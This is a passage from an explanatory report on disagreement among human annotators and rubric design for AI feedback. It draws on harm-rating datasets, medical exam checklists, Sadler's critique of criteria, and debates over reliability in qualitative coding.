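The wording check used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot are. For three pairs of requests that seemed to mean the same thing, a person's two ratings were more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls while "ignoring alarms", and 0 to a request for a plan to raise its power while suppressing automatic shutdown. One researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and annotators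 may not have agreed. On average they rated the first reactor request 15 points higher than the second, so many may have noticed a difference. The evidence is stronger for two questions about finding weaknesses in an app. Their average ratings were 48 and 49, but 22% of annotators rated them more than 30 points apart.

### Could filtering remove people who are torn?

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing highly inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms reversed the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful in 18.6% of cases. That is a large effect for a routine cleaning step, and its meaning depends on how they measured inconsistency.

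PluriHarms contains no repeated items, so they couldn't see whether people changed their minds. They instead had language models sort the requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each annotator and theme:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme / variance expected in a random set of the same annotator's ratings

A ratio well below 1 means that the person rates requests on the same theme similarly. A ratio near 1 means that the theme makes no difference to their ratings, which the researchers take as a sign of weak or absent preferences. They classify annotators with ratios above the median as inconsistent, so the filter removes half of all annotators.

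But requests on the same theme aren't equally harmful. Suppose two annotators rate five requests about privacy, ranging from a question about a company's public records to a plan for stalking someone, and each annotator's ratings have a variance of 800 in random sets. The first annotator rates all five requests 90, which gives a ratio of 0. The second rates them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, which have a variance of 800 and so give a ratio of 1. The filter keeps the first annotator and may well remove the second, who seems to have read the requests more carefully.

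In a real example from PluriHarms, two requests concern school records, one about how the school handles grades and the other about pupils' personal details. Annotators rated the first 28 on average and the second 51. Ghafouri and colleagues themselves consider the second request more harmful, yet annotators who rate it higher increase their own inconsistency ratio.

This may also help explain why the more consistent half rated requests 13.2 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude from this difference that unstable judgements are biased towards leniency. But people who rate every request on an alarming theme as harmful will also have high ratings and a low ratio. If this is the explanation, the filter favours people who judge by topic, and the labels become stricter because the pool of annotators has changed rather than because there is less noise.

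Another test casts doubt on whether the filter simply reveals the right answers. Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five annotators per request and compared their majority verdicts with those of the full pool. The verdict flipped on 17 requests when they drew only from the consistent half of the annotators, and on 11 when they drew only from the inconsistent half. Nothing in the data shows whether the flipped verdicts are better than the originals.

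Even a true repeat test could penalise thoughtful people. Someone who sees good arguments on both sides of the Kanye West question may rate the same answer differently on two days because a different argument seemed stronger each time. Ghafouri and colleagues attributed only one case to genuine ambivalence, in which a person gave scores of 63 and 85 to a chatbot that had agreed with a political statement about insurrection. A rule that removed anyone whose scores differed by 15 points or more would have removed this person but kept someone who always gave 100 without thinking.

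Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that filtering may discard valid information, and they suggest giving less weight to partly consistent answers as a gentler alternative. They leave open whether either method produces better reward models. They make a strong case that developers should check whether annotators have stable preferences, but the 18.6% figure is weaker evidence that the annotators they removed lacked such preferences.

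### What repeated judgements can separate

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, offer a statistical framework for separating interpretation from error. For annotator i labelling item j on occasion t, they write:

label(i, j, t) depends on μ(j) + δ(i, j), β(j), ρ(i) and σ(i, j, t)

Here μ is the interpretation of the item that people generally share, and δ is this annotator's stable departure from it. Together they give the label that the annotator considers right. The other terms affect whether the annotator gives that label. β is the difficulty of the item for everyone, ρ is the annotator's general tendency, such as strictness or carelessness, and σ is momentary noise, such as tiredness. If a task has one correct answer that everyone is trying to find, δ disappears.

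With one vote per person, a developer can't tell these apart. Suppose the five annotators judge the lock-picking reply several times, weeks apart, along with many other replies. If one of the two dissenters changes to "not harmful" the second time, the first vote was probably noise. If all five keep changing their minds about this reply but not about others, the reply is hard to judge. A dissenter who calls nearly everything harmful is strict in general. But if a dissenter is no stricter than the others on other replies, calls this one harmful every time, and still defends the label after reviewing it, the disagreement reflects a stable difference in interpretation.

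The framework therefore needs several annotators to label the same items, repeat at least some of those items, and then review their own earlier labels. Few datasets include all three steps. Chew and colleagues used VariErr, in which four annotators judged whether one sentence followed from the other in 500 pairs and explained each label. Two months later, the same annotators saw everyone's labels and explanations without names and said which made sense.

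Chew and colleagues defined error in two ways. When they counted any departure from the consensus as an error, ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of error of other items. This is partly because they called an item ambiguous if annotators had accepted more than one label for it. When they counted a label as an error only if the annotator who gave it later rejected it, ambiguous items had about a third lower odds of error than other items. Annotators generally stood by their labels on items where others disagreed, which one wouldn't expect if those labels were slips.

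Chew and colleagues also modelled who accepted whose labels. They expected most of the variation to come from the items if annotators were all seeking one truth. If annotators had their own truths, most would come from the people who wrote the labels and from particular pairs who tended to accept or reject each other's reasoning. They conclude that VariErr is closer to the second case, but their estimates are more mixed. The largest variance, 1.16, came from how strictly people judged labels, followed by 0.94 for items, 0.23 for pairs and 0.02 for writers. With only four annotators, all of these estimates are rough. Chew and colleagues also point out that pairs may agree because they share a shortcut or received the same training.

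VariErr can't fully separate noise from interpretation either, because nobody labelled the sentences from scratch a second time. Chew and colleagues scored each original label in two ways and treated the two scores as if they came from separate occasions. If an annotator later rejected a label, the label could have been a slip, or the annotator could have changed their mind.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, and at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. They estimate that a basic version of this test would be affordable. For a project with 10,000 judgements at $0.50 each, repeating 5% would add $250 to a budget of $5,000.

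Repeated labels still don't separate two of the four sources of disagreement. Annotators who read "harmful" broadly or narrowly can each be consistent, and so can annotators who share a definition but weigh the risks differently. In the framework, both differences fall under δ. To start separating them under prescriptive instructions, *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) suggests having annotators record the guideline behind each label, and notes that this link is otherwise lost. If the two who called the lock-picking reply harmful cite a rule against helping with break-ins and the other three cite a rule that allows general information, the developer has found a conflict in the guidelines and can fix it. If all five cite the same rule, they may still understand it differently, and the developer would have to ask them what they took it to mean before concluding that their values differ.

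## Do checklists miss expert performance?

Detailed guidelines help annotators agree, but whoever writes them must decide what matters before seeing the work. Medical educators have argued for decades about whether examiners who follow a checklist can tell an expert from a thorough beginner. Much of their evidence comes from the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), which dates from the 1970s. Candidates perform a task at each of a series of stations, such as interviewing an actor who plays a patient. An examiner ticks off the candidate's actions on a checklist, gives a global rating, or does both. A global rating is a holistic judgement of the performance, on one scale or a few broad ones.

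### Experienced doctors with low checklist scores

*OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999) compared 14 clinical clerks (medical students on placement), 14 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 14 practising family physicians. Each interviewed two actors playing psychiatric patients. The family physicians got better global ratings than the less experienced groups but worse checklist scores. Someone who saw only the checklist scores would have concluded that doctors get worse at interviewing with experience.

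The likely reason is that a checklist rewards thoroughness. A student who has no idea what is wrong asks about everything, and each question on the list earns a point. An experienced doctor suspects a diagnosis early and asks only the few questions that would confirm it or rule it out.

In *The challenge of creating new OSCE measures* (2002), Hodges and colleagues later looked for this difference by classifying every utterance in recorded interviews by groups of the same size and experience. Questions made up 76% of the clerks' utterances and 67% of the family physicians'. The physicians used the other third largely for empathic comments, information and summaries, which get no credit on a checklist that only counts questions. But the groups differed significantly only in how they used summaries, and Hodges and colleagues concluded that the patterns were too subtle to be counted. The percentages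 also don't show which questions the physicians left out, or whether they were right to leave them out.

Experienced doctors sometimes get low checklist scores because they have made mistakes. *Attending Physician Adherence to a 29-Component Central Venous Catheter Bundle Checklist* tested senior doctors on a simulator as they inserted a central venous catheter, a tube that goes into a large vein. Only 12 of 67 reached the passing score for a vein in the neck. Their median score of 76% was still about twice the 37% that residents got before training, so scores on this checklist did reflect experience. Doctors who skip a question may have already worked out the answer, but skipping a sterile drape is a mistake however experienced the doctor is.

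### Later evidence on checklists and ratings

Twenty years after the psychiatric interviews, Wood and Pugh complained that a finding from two stations had become "a doctrine". They analysed 27 stations at which residents in their first four years of internal medicine received both ratings and checklist scores. Only one station had ratings that rose with training and checklist scores that did not. At 13 stations, both rose equally. However, these residents were all still in training, while the doctors with low checklist scores in 1999 had finished training. If doctors start taking shortcuts later in their careers, the new study could have missed the effect.

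A broader comparison also favours checklists more than their reputation suggests. *Shining a spotlight on scoring in the OSCE* (Homer, Fuller and Hallam, 2020) cites a systematic review by Ilgen and colleagues (2015) of 45 studies that used both checklists and global ratings to assess simulated clinical work. Examiners agreed with one another about equally well on both forms, with an average reliability of 0.81 for checklists and 0.78 for global ratings. Scores on the two forms correlated at 0.76, close to the limit of about 0.79 that measurement error alone would impose at these reliabilities, so the forms seem to measure nearly the same thing. But if one examiner fills in both, a good or bad impression can make them look more alike than they are. Global ratings were more consistent from one station to the next (0.80 against 0.69). Nearly half the studies were about surgery, where leaving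 out a step is probably less often a sign of skill than in an interview.

The overlap between checklist scores and global ratings can vary widely even within one exam. In Khan and Khan's *Correlation between task-based checklists and global rating scores* (2025), 93 medical students in Saudi Arabia went through 20 stations, and at nearly all of them one examiner gave both scores. The two scores shared between 35% and 87% of their variation, depending on the station. The figure was below 50% at three of the five stations where students asked about a patient's history, the task closest to the psychiatric interviews. The lowest figure came from a physical examination on which students averaged 98%, which left little variation for either form to measure.

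In emergency care, the checklist did badly. Dankbaar, Stegers-Jager and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training*, studied 144 Dutch residents who each treated one simulated patient at the end of a two-week course. Eight examiners then scored videos of 22 of them. In this table, agreement is an intraclass correlation, where 1 means that examiners gave identical scores:

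| Instrument | Agreement | Examiners needed for a reliability of 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist: was each critical decision correct? | 0.30 | 13 |
| Checklist: was it timely? | 0.39 | 5 |
| Six ratings of clinical skill | 0.49 | 4 |
| Three ratings of communication | 0.27 | 13 |
| One global rating from 1 to 10 | 0.50 | 4 |

The examiners, who included surgeons, anaesthetists and emergency physicians, told Dankbaar and colleagues that they disagreed about which checklist items were relevant, even though one might expect people to agree more about whether a doctor supplied oxygen than about how good the doctor was. The residents' scores on a knowledge test were almost uncorrelated with their checklist scores and weakly correlated with their global ratings.

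Dankbaar and colleagues conclude that global scales should replace checklists in general, but their data can't support so broad a claim. In the two cases on video, the original examiners had ticked more than 90% of the items, so the residents' scores may have been too similar for a fair test of the checklist's reliability. The explanation about thoroughness doesn't fit well either, since the checklist had only about eight critical decisions per case.

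### High scores despite serious errors

A trainee can also score well on a checklist without being competent. For *Comparing the use of global rating scale with checklists* (2011), Ma, Zalunardo and colleagues filmed 34 first-year residents inserting a central venous catheter on a simulator. Two trained evaluators scored each video with a 10-item checklist, a 21-item checklist and a global rating scale. They judged 13 residents not competent to do the procedure alone, yet 11 of the 13 scored at least 80% on the checklists. Of those 11, five had seriously breached sterility, four had let go of the guidewire, which can slip into the patient's vein, and two had made more than six attempts.

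The longer checklist included "Maintain sterile technique" and "Never let go of the guidewire", but each counted for only one item in 21. A resident who contaminated the equipment and did everything else correctly would still have scored 95%. The scoring formula was therefore a bigger problem than what the list left out. The evaluators' checklist totals matched closely (correlations of 0.88 and 0.89), but their judgments of competence agreed only moderately (kappa of 0.52), so a developer who chose an instrument by its reliability would have picked a checklist.

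Ma and colleagues had no independent measure of competence, so they treated the global verdict as the standard. The recorded errors make that choice easier to accept. Every resident who scored below 80% on the checklist was incompetent by the global verdict, so only low checklist scores were informative.

Choosing better items can improve a checklist. *Clinically Discriminating Checklists Versus Thoroughness Checklists* (Yudkowsky, Park and colleagues, 2014) started with six cases with about 20 items each. Four clinicians picked the items that would help a doctor decide between competing diagnoses. When Yudkowsky and colleagues rescored 155 students on these items alone, the average item separated strong from weak students better (0.42 against 0.28 on a discrimination index). The actors who filled in the checklists were also more accurate on these items. A broader estimate of how well the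 scores would generalise barely rose, from 0.504 to 0.533. The shorter lists were therefore at least as good, and they gave no credit for questions students ask out of habit.

Weighting items also helps, though mostly near the pass mark. Homer and colleagues defend a newer kind of checklist that groups small actions into larger items and gives important ones more points. In their final-year exam, a student could earn 0, 2 or 4 points for exploring whether a patient's carer was under strain, but only 0 or 2 for hand hygiene. When they rescored the exam with every item worth one point, the result changed for eight candidates. That was 3% of all candidates, but about 30% of the borderline group if, as they assumed, a tenth of candidates were borderline. They can't show that the weighted decisions were right, but the weighted scores matched examiners' overall grades slightly better.

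### Sadler's argument against preset criteria

In *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* (2009), the education researcher D. Royce Sadler compares analytic and holistic grading. In analytic grading, assessors judge one criterion at a time, while in holistic grading they bring in criteria only afterwards, to explain their verdict. Sadler argues that even error-free assessors would often reach different grades by the two methods. Better items and weights would not resolve this objection. The argument covers work with no single right answer, such as essays, designs and clinical consultations. It doesn't apply to a technical solution that only has to be correct, efficient and robust, because those three criteria cover everything that matters about it.

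"Indeterminacy" means that a list of criteria and a formula can't produce a valid grade for every work, however carefully an assessor applies them. More information would clear up an ambiguous criterion, but it wouldn't remove indeterminacy. Sadler supports the claim with six observations, developed in conversations with university teachers.

Assessors usually form an overall view while noticing particular strengths and faults, then fill in the criteria later instead of working through them one at a time. Some decide the total first and divide the points among the categories to match it. The category scores are therefore partly a result of the grade, although they appear to be its source.

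Assessors also see work whose overall quality doesn't match the sum of its scores on each criterion. They may find an essay brilliant even though it isn't outstanding on every criterion, or mediocre even though it does well on each. Many trust their overall judgement and quietly adjust the separate scores to match it.

Sometimes the assessor realizes while reading the work that a quality missing from the list is crucial, and can name it. Sadler calls this an emergent criterion. Counting it would break the assessor's promise to students to use only the published list, but ignoring it would mean giving a grade the assessor believes is wrong.

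Fourth, criteria overlap. "Coherence" and "structure" may look distinct, but an assessor who has scored one can find little left to score under the other.

Different teachers also use different lists for the same kind of work, usually without asking whether one is better. Published lists for essays typically contain 6 to 12 criteria, but Sadler once collected more than 50. In medicine, *Evidence based checklists for objective structured clinical examinations* notes that doctors often disagree about which items to include and how to weight them, partly because they trained in different places.

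Assessors may agree on the total while disagreeing about its parts. If one gives an essay 4 for argument and 2 for style and another gives it 2 and 4, both totals are 6, but the student would get opposite advice from the two assessors.

Sadler faults both the list of criteria and the formula that adds up their scores. Adding scores rewards polish even when the work fails to address the task, and it misses how criteria interact. For example, a bold claim may strengthen an essay with strong evidence and weaken one without it, but boldness adds the same number of points to both. Six criteria form 15 pairs that could interact in this way, and 42 larger combinations. Sadler describes alternatives to addition, such as requiring a minimum on every criterion, but doubts that any workable formula could reproduce an expert's judgement.

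Sadler proposes a strict test of whether a list covers quality. It has two parts, and the list fails if anyone can find or create either of these:

- a work that is undoubtedly outstanding but doesn't excel on every criterion
- a work that is strong on every criterion but isn't of high quality

If the global ratings were right, the family physicians are examples of the first kind. The residents who broke sterility are close to the second kind, although they lost a few points. The chest-pain answer that buried the advice to call an ambulance is a clearer example of the second kind, because it met all five criteria and most of the imagined annotators still preferred the other answer.

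The test and Sadler's argument are both limited because they rely on an assessor's holistic judgement to recognise outstanding work without the list. Sadler accepts that no independent method exists for validating such judgements. When the list and the judgement differ, it therefore takes further evidence, such as a contaminated needle, to show which is wrong.

### The case for explicit criteria

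Holistic judgements have their own faults, and Sadler lists several that researchers have recorded since the 1920s. An average essay gets a lower grade after a run of excellent ones, knowing that a student is diligent can raise the grade, and assessors may be biased by race, ethnicity or gender. They also become stricter or more lenient as they work through a pile. Separate criteria don't remove these problems, because an assessor can be biased on each one, but they give a student or supervisor something specific to challenge.

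An examiner's overall impression of a candidate can mislead. *Comparing scoring instruments for the performance assessment of professional competencies*, a University of Ottawa dissertation, analysed 1,587 candidates and 190 physician examiners in a Canadian licensing exam. For each of two cases, one physician filled in a checklist and another a rating scale, and both rated how the candidate interacted with the patient. The rating scales had higher internal consistency (0.87 and 0.79 for the two cases, against 0.55 and 0.64 for the checklists). But their scores correlated most strongly with the interaction ratings, so they may have measured bedside manner more than the clinical expertise they were meant to measure.

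Fairness is another reason to publish criteria. Students know what assessors will look for, and assessors ask the same questions about everyone's work. Sadler accepts these aims but thinks students could learn the grounds for a grade in other ways, for example by judging many pieces of work themselves.

Explicit criteria also make feedback more useful. *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography* tested 45 physicians on ultrasound scans of the heart. Both a checklist and a global rating distinguished physicians by level of expertise, but the checklist was more reliable and could identify which views of the heart a physician needed to practice. Its items used five-point scales, which may explain why it did better than yes-or-no checklists in other studies. Jonsson, Panadero and colleagues (2025), in *Using rubrics for formative purposes*, found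 that rubrics improved students' work most when teachers explained them and students revised after getting feedback.

Panadero and Jonsson (2020), in *A critical review of the arguments against the use of rubrics*, object that several critics rely on anecdotes or personal experience. According to Chartered College's *Revitalising rubrics*, they found little empirical support for any of the five main criticisms, and most of the remaining concerns disappear when teachers use rubrics to help students learn instead of to grade them. The objection about anecdotes is fair to raise against Sadler, who doesn't count how often each of the problems he observes occurs. It is weaker against the point about addition, because anyone can check that adding scores can hide a serious fault. The evidence about learning is less reassuring for developers who turn rubric scores into rewards, because they are also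 grading.

### What carries over to AI answers

Rubrics have almost the same problem as checklists when they add up unequal items. In the chest-pain rubric, an answer that never mentioned an ambulance could still earn 7 of the 12 points. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) describes a test by Ismail and colleagues with five difficult medical scenarios and 184 weighted criteria. The language models met 80 to 90% of the simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32 to 42% of the critical ones. Like the residents with the catheters, they did the routine parts well but often failed at the parts where a mistake could harm someone.

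Jiang and colleagues recommend a cap that other points can't offset. If the cap were 0.3, the answer without an ambulance would score at most 0.3 however much else it covered. They haven't tested this design proposal. A cap also works only for dangers that the rubric's author thought of, so it doesn't help with emergent criteria.

The argument about expert shortcuts applies only partly to chatbots. The focused chest-pain answer scored lower on the rubric than the exhaustive one, much as the family physicians scored lower than the clerks. But when a doctor skips a question, an examiner can see whether the doctor still reaches the right diagnosis. When a chatbot leaves out a drug warning, the reader doesn't get it, whether or not the model had a reason to omit it. Jiang and colleagues add that clinical examiners generally treat a candidate's explanation as an account of the candidate's reasoning,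 which is much less safe to assume of a language model. Candidates also don't practise against the examiner's checklist thousands of times, as a model does when a developer trains it on rubric scores.

The clinical evidence for global ratings doesn't necessarily apply to judge models, because it comes from experienced doctors who know what to look for. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), three judge models gave free-form verdicts on reports. All three passed every correct report, but they also passed 75%, 83% and 100% of the reports that missed a finding. Their instructions hadn't told them to check for completeness, and they apparently needed that criterion in writing, though an expert might have checked without being told.

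More criteria aren't always better, though. Suppose a report must pass ten checks, and each check wrongly fails 5% of correct reports. If the errors are independent, only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of correct reports will pass all ten. This is another reason to prefer a short list of items that matter.

Splitting a judgement into criteria does not reliably bring judge models closer to people either. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) compared overall scores with scores on separate criteria, using two older models. It measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two sets of scores put essays in the same order. On one set of essays, GPT-4o's overall scores had a tau of 0.44 with people's, while its scores on five separate criteria reached 0.47 to 0.55 with an improved rubric. Llama 3.1 did better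 on the overall score (0.58) than on any criterion (at most 0.56). The human scores for the two approaches came from different datasets, so small differences are hard to interpret. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026), models agreed best with people on a dataset with one overall score, and the best result on another dataset with six separate scores was only 0.32. Those datasets contained different essays, so the number of scores may not be the only cause.

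## What do qualitative researchers say about coding judgements?

Qualitative researchers code interviews, field notes and written comments by labelling passages with short descriptions and grouping the labels into broader categories. They spend much of their time making these lists of categories, whereas examiners seldom decide what goes on the checklists they fill in. Qualitative researchers have long argued about how much of a person's meaning coding preserves, and about whether two researchers should end up with the same codes.

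### From a comment to a category

Suppose an annotator who preferred the shorter answer to the chest-pain question left this comment: "B has everything in it, but I had to hunt for the ambulance bit. If it was my dad I'd have stopped reading."

A researcher usually begins with open coding, which means labelling whatever seems to matter without a fixed list. The labels here might be "credits completeness", "urgent step hard to find", "imagines own family" and "would give up reading". The researcher also writes memos, which are notes on what the labels might mean. One might be about whether this annotator minded the answer's length or its order.

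Next the researcher compares the comment with others. If several annotators complain about long answers, the researcher might try the category "dislikes length". Suppose another annotator then praises a long answer about tax. This is a negative case, one that doesn't fit the emerging pattern, and researchers look for such cases to avoid settling on their first idea. It suggests that annotators mind length mainly when someone needs to act fast, so the researcher changes the category to "urgent action comes too late" and rereads the earlier comments.

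The finished codes go into a codebook with rules for applying them. In *Perceptions and Awareness of Healthcare Professionals Regarding FAIR Data Principles*, a study of health workers in Saudi Arabia, each entry had a definition of 50 to 75 words, rules on what to include and exclude, and example quotations. With such an entry, a second person can code new comments. The original comment shrinks at each step:

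| Step | What remains | What has gone |
|---|---|---|
| Open coding | Four labels attached to the annotator's words | The "but" that weighs one point against another |
| Revised category | "Urgent action comes too late" | The credit for completeness, and the father |
| Applying the codebook | "Yes" for this code | How much the delay mattered |
| Counting | One of 14 such comments out of 60 | Which answer the comment was about |

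A rubric loses much the same things as coding does, but a qualitative researcher normally keeps the comment and the memos and can go back to them.

Published studies compress their material just as heavily. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020) draws on 24 interviews, field notes and company documents about image annotation. The researchers drew up 28 open codes, grouped them under seven broader categories and chose one core idea, "imposition of meaning". One open code covered the workers' hopes and dreams, which nobody could guess from the core idea. Readers can find it because the researchers published the codes with a short memo on each.

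Some researchers start from a rubric instead. In *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis* (2025), experts scored language models' output on a rubric and added comments, which the researchers then sorted under the rubric's criteria. Comments sorted this way help explain the scores but are less likely to reveal that the rubric lacks a criterion.

### The same act in different settings

Even an annotator's full comment may leave out what a judgement depends on. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz (1973), in *The Interpretation of Cultures*, explains why with an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Three boys quickly close their right eyelids. One has a twitch, one is winking at a friend, and one is making fun of the wink. A camera would record the same movement each time. Ryle called a report of the movement alone, however detailed, a "thin description". A thick description explains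 what the movement means to the people involved, which depends on their conventions, audience and purpose.

Geertz adds a story he recorded in Morocco in 1968 about events in 1912. Robbers attacked the shop of a trader named Cohen and killed two visitors. Cohen seized the sheep of the robbers' tribe with the help of a local sheikh, and after long talks the tribe let him keep 500 as compensation. When he drove them home, the French authorities accused him of spying for rebels, jailed him and took the sheep. Cohen and the tribes saw the sheep as settling a debt, while the French took the same flock as a sign that he was working with the enemy.

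A click on a chatbot's thumbs-down button, like the movement of an eyelid, doesn't show why it happened. The user may have spotted a mistake, received correct but unwelcome news, or touched the button by accident.

Annotators who judge other people's conversations usually know even less. Suppose a user asks for a two-line message to tell a sister that they won't be at her wedding. The chatbot writes something polite that gives no reason, and an annotator marks it down as cold. The annotator doesn't know who asked, whether the two are close or haven't spoken for years, why the user wanted only two lines, or what happened after the user sent them. A rubric with fifty criteria about the wording would have the same limitation as the slow-motion film.

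Developers can give evaluators some of the context. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), four trained evaluators judged 60 language-model interpretations of excerpts from interviews with teachers. The evaluators could read the full transcripts, so they could see what was said before and after each excerpt, but not what happened in the teachers' classrooms.

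More context doesn't always improve a judgement. "Paris" is the right answer whoever asks for the capital of France. Context can also bias people, as it does assessors who know the student they are marking. A developer has to decide which facts about the user should count, and users may not want strangers to have those facts.

### Should two coders agree?

Many researchers have a second person code some of the material, then calculate kappa or a similar statistic to measure intercoder reliability. If someone else using the same codebook codes the passages the same way, the definitions are probably clear and the findings probably aren't one person's invention. *Navigating Consensus in Team-Based Qualitative Research* (Halpin, 2025) cites O'Connor and Joffe (2020) for the related view that working in teams makes an analysis more rigorous and less biased.

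*A mixed‐methods study of staff perspectives on the barriers and facilitators*, about alcohol and drug treatment, followed O'Connor and Joffe's method. One researcher coded all the interviews and wrote a codebook. A second used it to code ten of them independently, and the team revised the coding framework wherever kappa was below 0.41. The team used kappa to find unclear codes as well as to show that the finished ones were reliable.

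The psychologists Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke, in *One size fits all?*, object to treating this test as a general requirement. A journal reviewer had told them to discuss how they "attempted to avoid bias", which they think misunderstands their method, reflexive thematic analysis. In this method, researchers have no codebook. They develop themes as they code, and use their own experience to interpret the data. For example, in a study of foreign domestic helpers in Hong Kong, one of the researchers, Ho, had employed such helpers and worked as a junior nurse, and used both experiences to think about what the interviewees left unsaid. A second coder with a different past would probably notice other things, and neither reading would be the only correct one. For work of this kind, Braun and Clarke call reliability tests "illogical, incoherent and ultimately meaningless". They accept that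 other kinds of thematic analysis, with fixed codebooks and several coders, have different standards.

One worry is that a reflexive researcher could project almost anything onto an interview. Braun and Clarke expect researchers to state their assumptions and give reviewers twenty questions to ask about a study. Researchers can also show their findings to the people they interviewed or compare the interviews with other records. These checks test whether an interpretation is defensible, not whether another person would have reached it. They take readers more time than a kappa value does, and people can disagree about whether a study has passed.

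McDonald, Schoenebeck and Forte (2019), in *Reliability and Inter-rater Reliability in Qualitative Research*, recommend choosing the test to suit the purpose. They examined papers from two conferences on how people use computers, published from 2016 to 2018. About two-thirds of the qualitative papers described some form of agreement, but only about one in nine reported a statistic. This table summarises part of their advice and adds comparable tasks in AI:

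| What the researchers are doing | Should they measure agreement? | Comparable task in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing material among coders who use fixed codes | Yes | Applying a finished rubric |
| Reporting how often something occurs | Yes | Estimating the share of unsafe replies |
| Working out the codes | Not as proof of quality, though it can locate disagreements | Deciding what a rubric should include |
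| Seeking views that the usual categories leave out | Perhaps not, since it can push those views aside | Asking a minority group what offends it |

An agreement test therefore suits a finished rubric much better than the discussions that lead to one. A developer who demands agreement too early may discard the remark about hunting for the ambulance because only one annotator made it.

A code is easy to apply when it needs little interpretation, however many options it has. McDonald and colleagues suggest that yes-or-no coding probably needs only one coder because it is easy, but this advice transfers badly to human feedback. Röttger and colleagues asked people a yes-or-no question, whether they personally found posts hateful, and people often disagreed.

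There is also no natural threshold for enough agreement. *Tied together like a woven hat*, a study of sobriety among Alaska Natives, required a kappa of at least 0.90 for 25 broad categories but only 0.60 for 220 finer ones. It justified the lower threshold by arguing that insisting on very high reliability can reduce validity, especially in research that aims to discover something new. Merging codes is an easy way to raise agreement. If coders filed "urgent action comes too late" under "badly organised", they would probably agree more often, but a developer would know less about what to fix.

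High agreement can also have causes other than the codebook. Coders who wrote it together may share an understanding they never wrote down, and a junior coder may defer to a senior one. *Inter-coder agreement in qualitative coding* warns that statistics from a single team risk creating an "illusion of rigor". A fairer test of a rubric would be to give it to people who had no part in writing it.

### Who chooses the annotators' categories?

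Both sides of the dispute over reliability usually have in mind researchers who can choose their own codes, but annotators rarely can. In 2019 Miceli and colleagues did several weeks of fieldwork at two companies that label images for clients. One, in Buenos Aires, employed about 200 people, mostly from very poor neighbourhoods. The other, in Sofia, worked with refugees and migrants from the Middle East.

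One client asked the Sofia company to label faces in phone pictures by sex, age and ethnicity. The instructions listed seven ethnicities: Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino and "Afroamerican". They had no separate category for people from the Middle East, where nearly all the company's workers came from. The age groups overlapped, so a 16-year-old could be a boy or a man. Yet the annotators found the task easy, and the one who managed it said that nobody had asked him anything about it. The founder explained that when in doubt, the company usually did what the client said. So if nobody asks questions, that may mean only that everyone has accepted the client's categories.

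The Buenos Aires team was once free to create its own categories, when a potential client wanted it to count and classify vehicles in video from a petrol station. The team began with cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans, and added pick-ups, SUVs and semi-trucks as they appeared, much as a researcher does in open coding. But the freedom made people uneasy, and a quality analyst said that they tried to "guess what the client would value the most". Annotators who compare chatbot replies may do the same, so some of the preferences a developer collects may be guesses about what the developer wants.

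Miceli and colleagues conclude that clients' interests shape labels more than annotators' personal biases do. Most annotators didn't feel that anyone was imposing anything on them. To explain this, Miceli and colleagues draw on the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who thought that powerful people's categories work best when everyone takes them for granted.

Some of what Miceli and colleagues heard has plainer explanations. Deadlines were short, and several workers said that clear instructions and fewer categories made the job easier. Many of the annotators in Sofia had limited English, so "it's easy" may have been a simplified answer. The researchers also chose companies with clear hierarchies and expected to find tensions over power there. The evidence that clients had the final say is strong, because both managers and annotators described it. Whether "imposition" is the best word for this is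 a matter of interpretation that a second coder's agreement wouldn't settle.

Annotators may do better work when they can talk to the people who wrote the instructions. In *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks*, Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues (2025) followed two groups for about a year at IBM. The annotators asked a chatbot difficult questions, searched for documents that would help it, and corrected its answers. Seven internal annotators could message the researchers or meet them by video. Forty external annotators communicated with them only through an intermediary at another company, who decided how to pass on the researchers' feedback.

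| Average per conversation | Pilot, external | Pilot, internal | Main task, external | Main task, internal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | 4.0 | 3.7 | 4.2 | 7.6 |
| Answers edited | 1.1 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| Searches | 1.0 | 1.0 | 6.2 | 12.7 |
| Different relevant passages | 4.5 | 4.0 | 7.3 | 17.1 |

The internal and external groups did similar work in the pilot, but their work diverged after the researchers gave feedback. In a later review, 110 of 127 internal conversations were kept, compared with 173 of 251 external ones. Much of the gap in the table comes from length, though. The internal group edited 92% of the chatbot's answers and the external group 71%, a smaller difference than the table's 7.0 against 3.0 suggests.

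The internal annotators also generally had more experience and earned an hourly wage, while the external ones were paid only for accepted conversations, which may have encouraged them to keep conversations short. The external group wrote about 5,000 conversations to the internal group's 1,500, and theirs were more varied. Because the annotators were writing conversations rather than rating them, the study is only indirect evidence about feedback templates, but it fits the idea that people can explain to one another what a written guideline leaves unclear.

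The six experts who wrote rubrics for travel planning and research tasks in *ARISE-RL* (2026) also had instructions to follow. Their handbook required each criterion to be a single assertion that someone could verify independently, with an explicit condition for passing. "The instruction to call an ambulance comes first" would qualify, but "A frightened person could use this answer" probably wouldn't unless the expert could break it down into things to check. The rule makes criteria easier to apply, but it favours qualities that experts already know how to put into words.

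### Why organisations accept the loss

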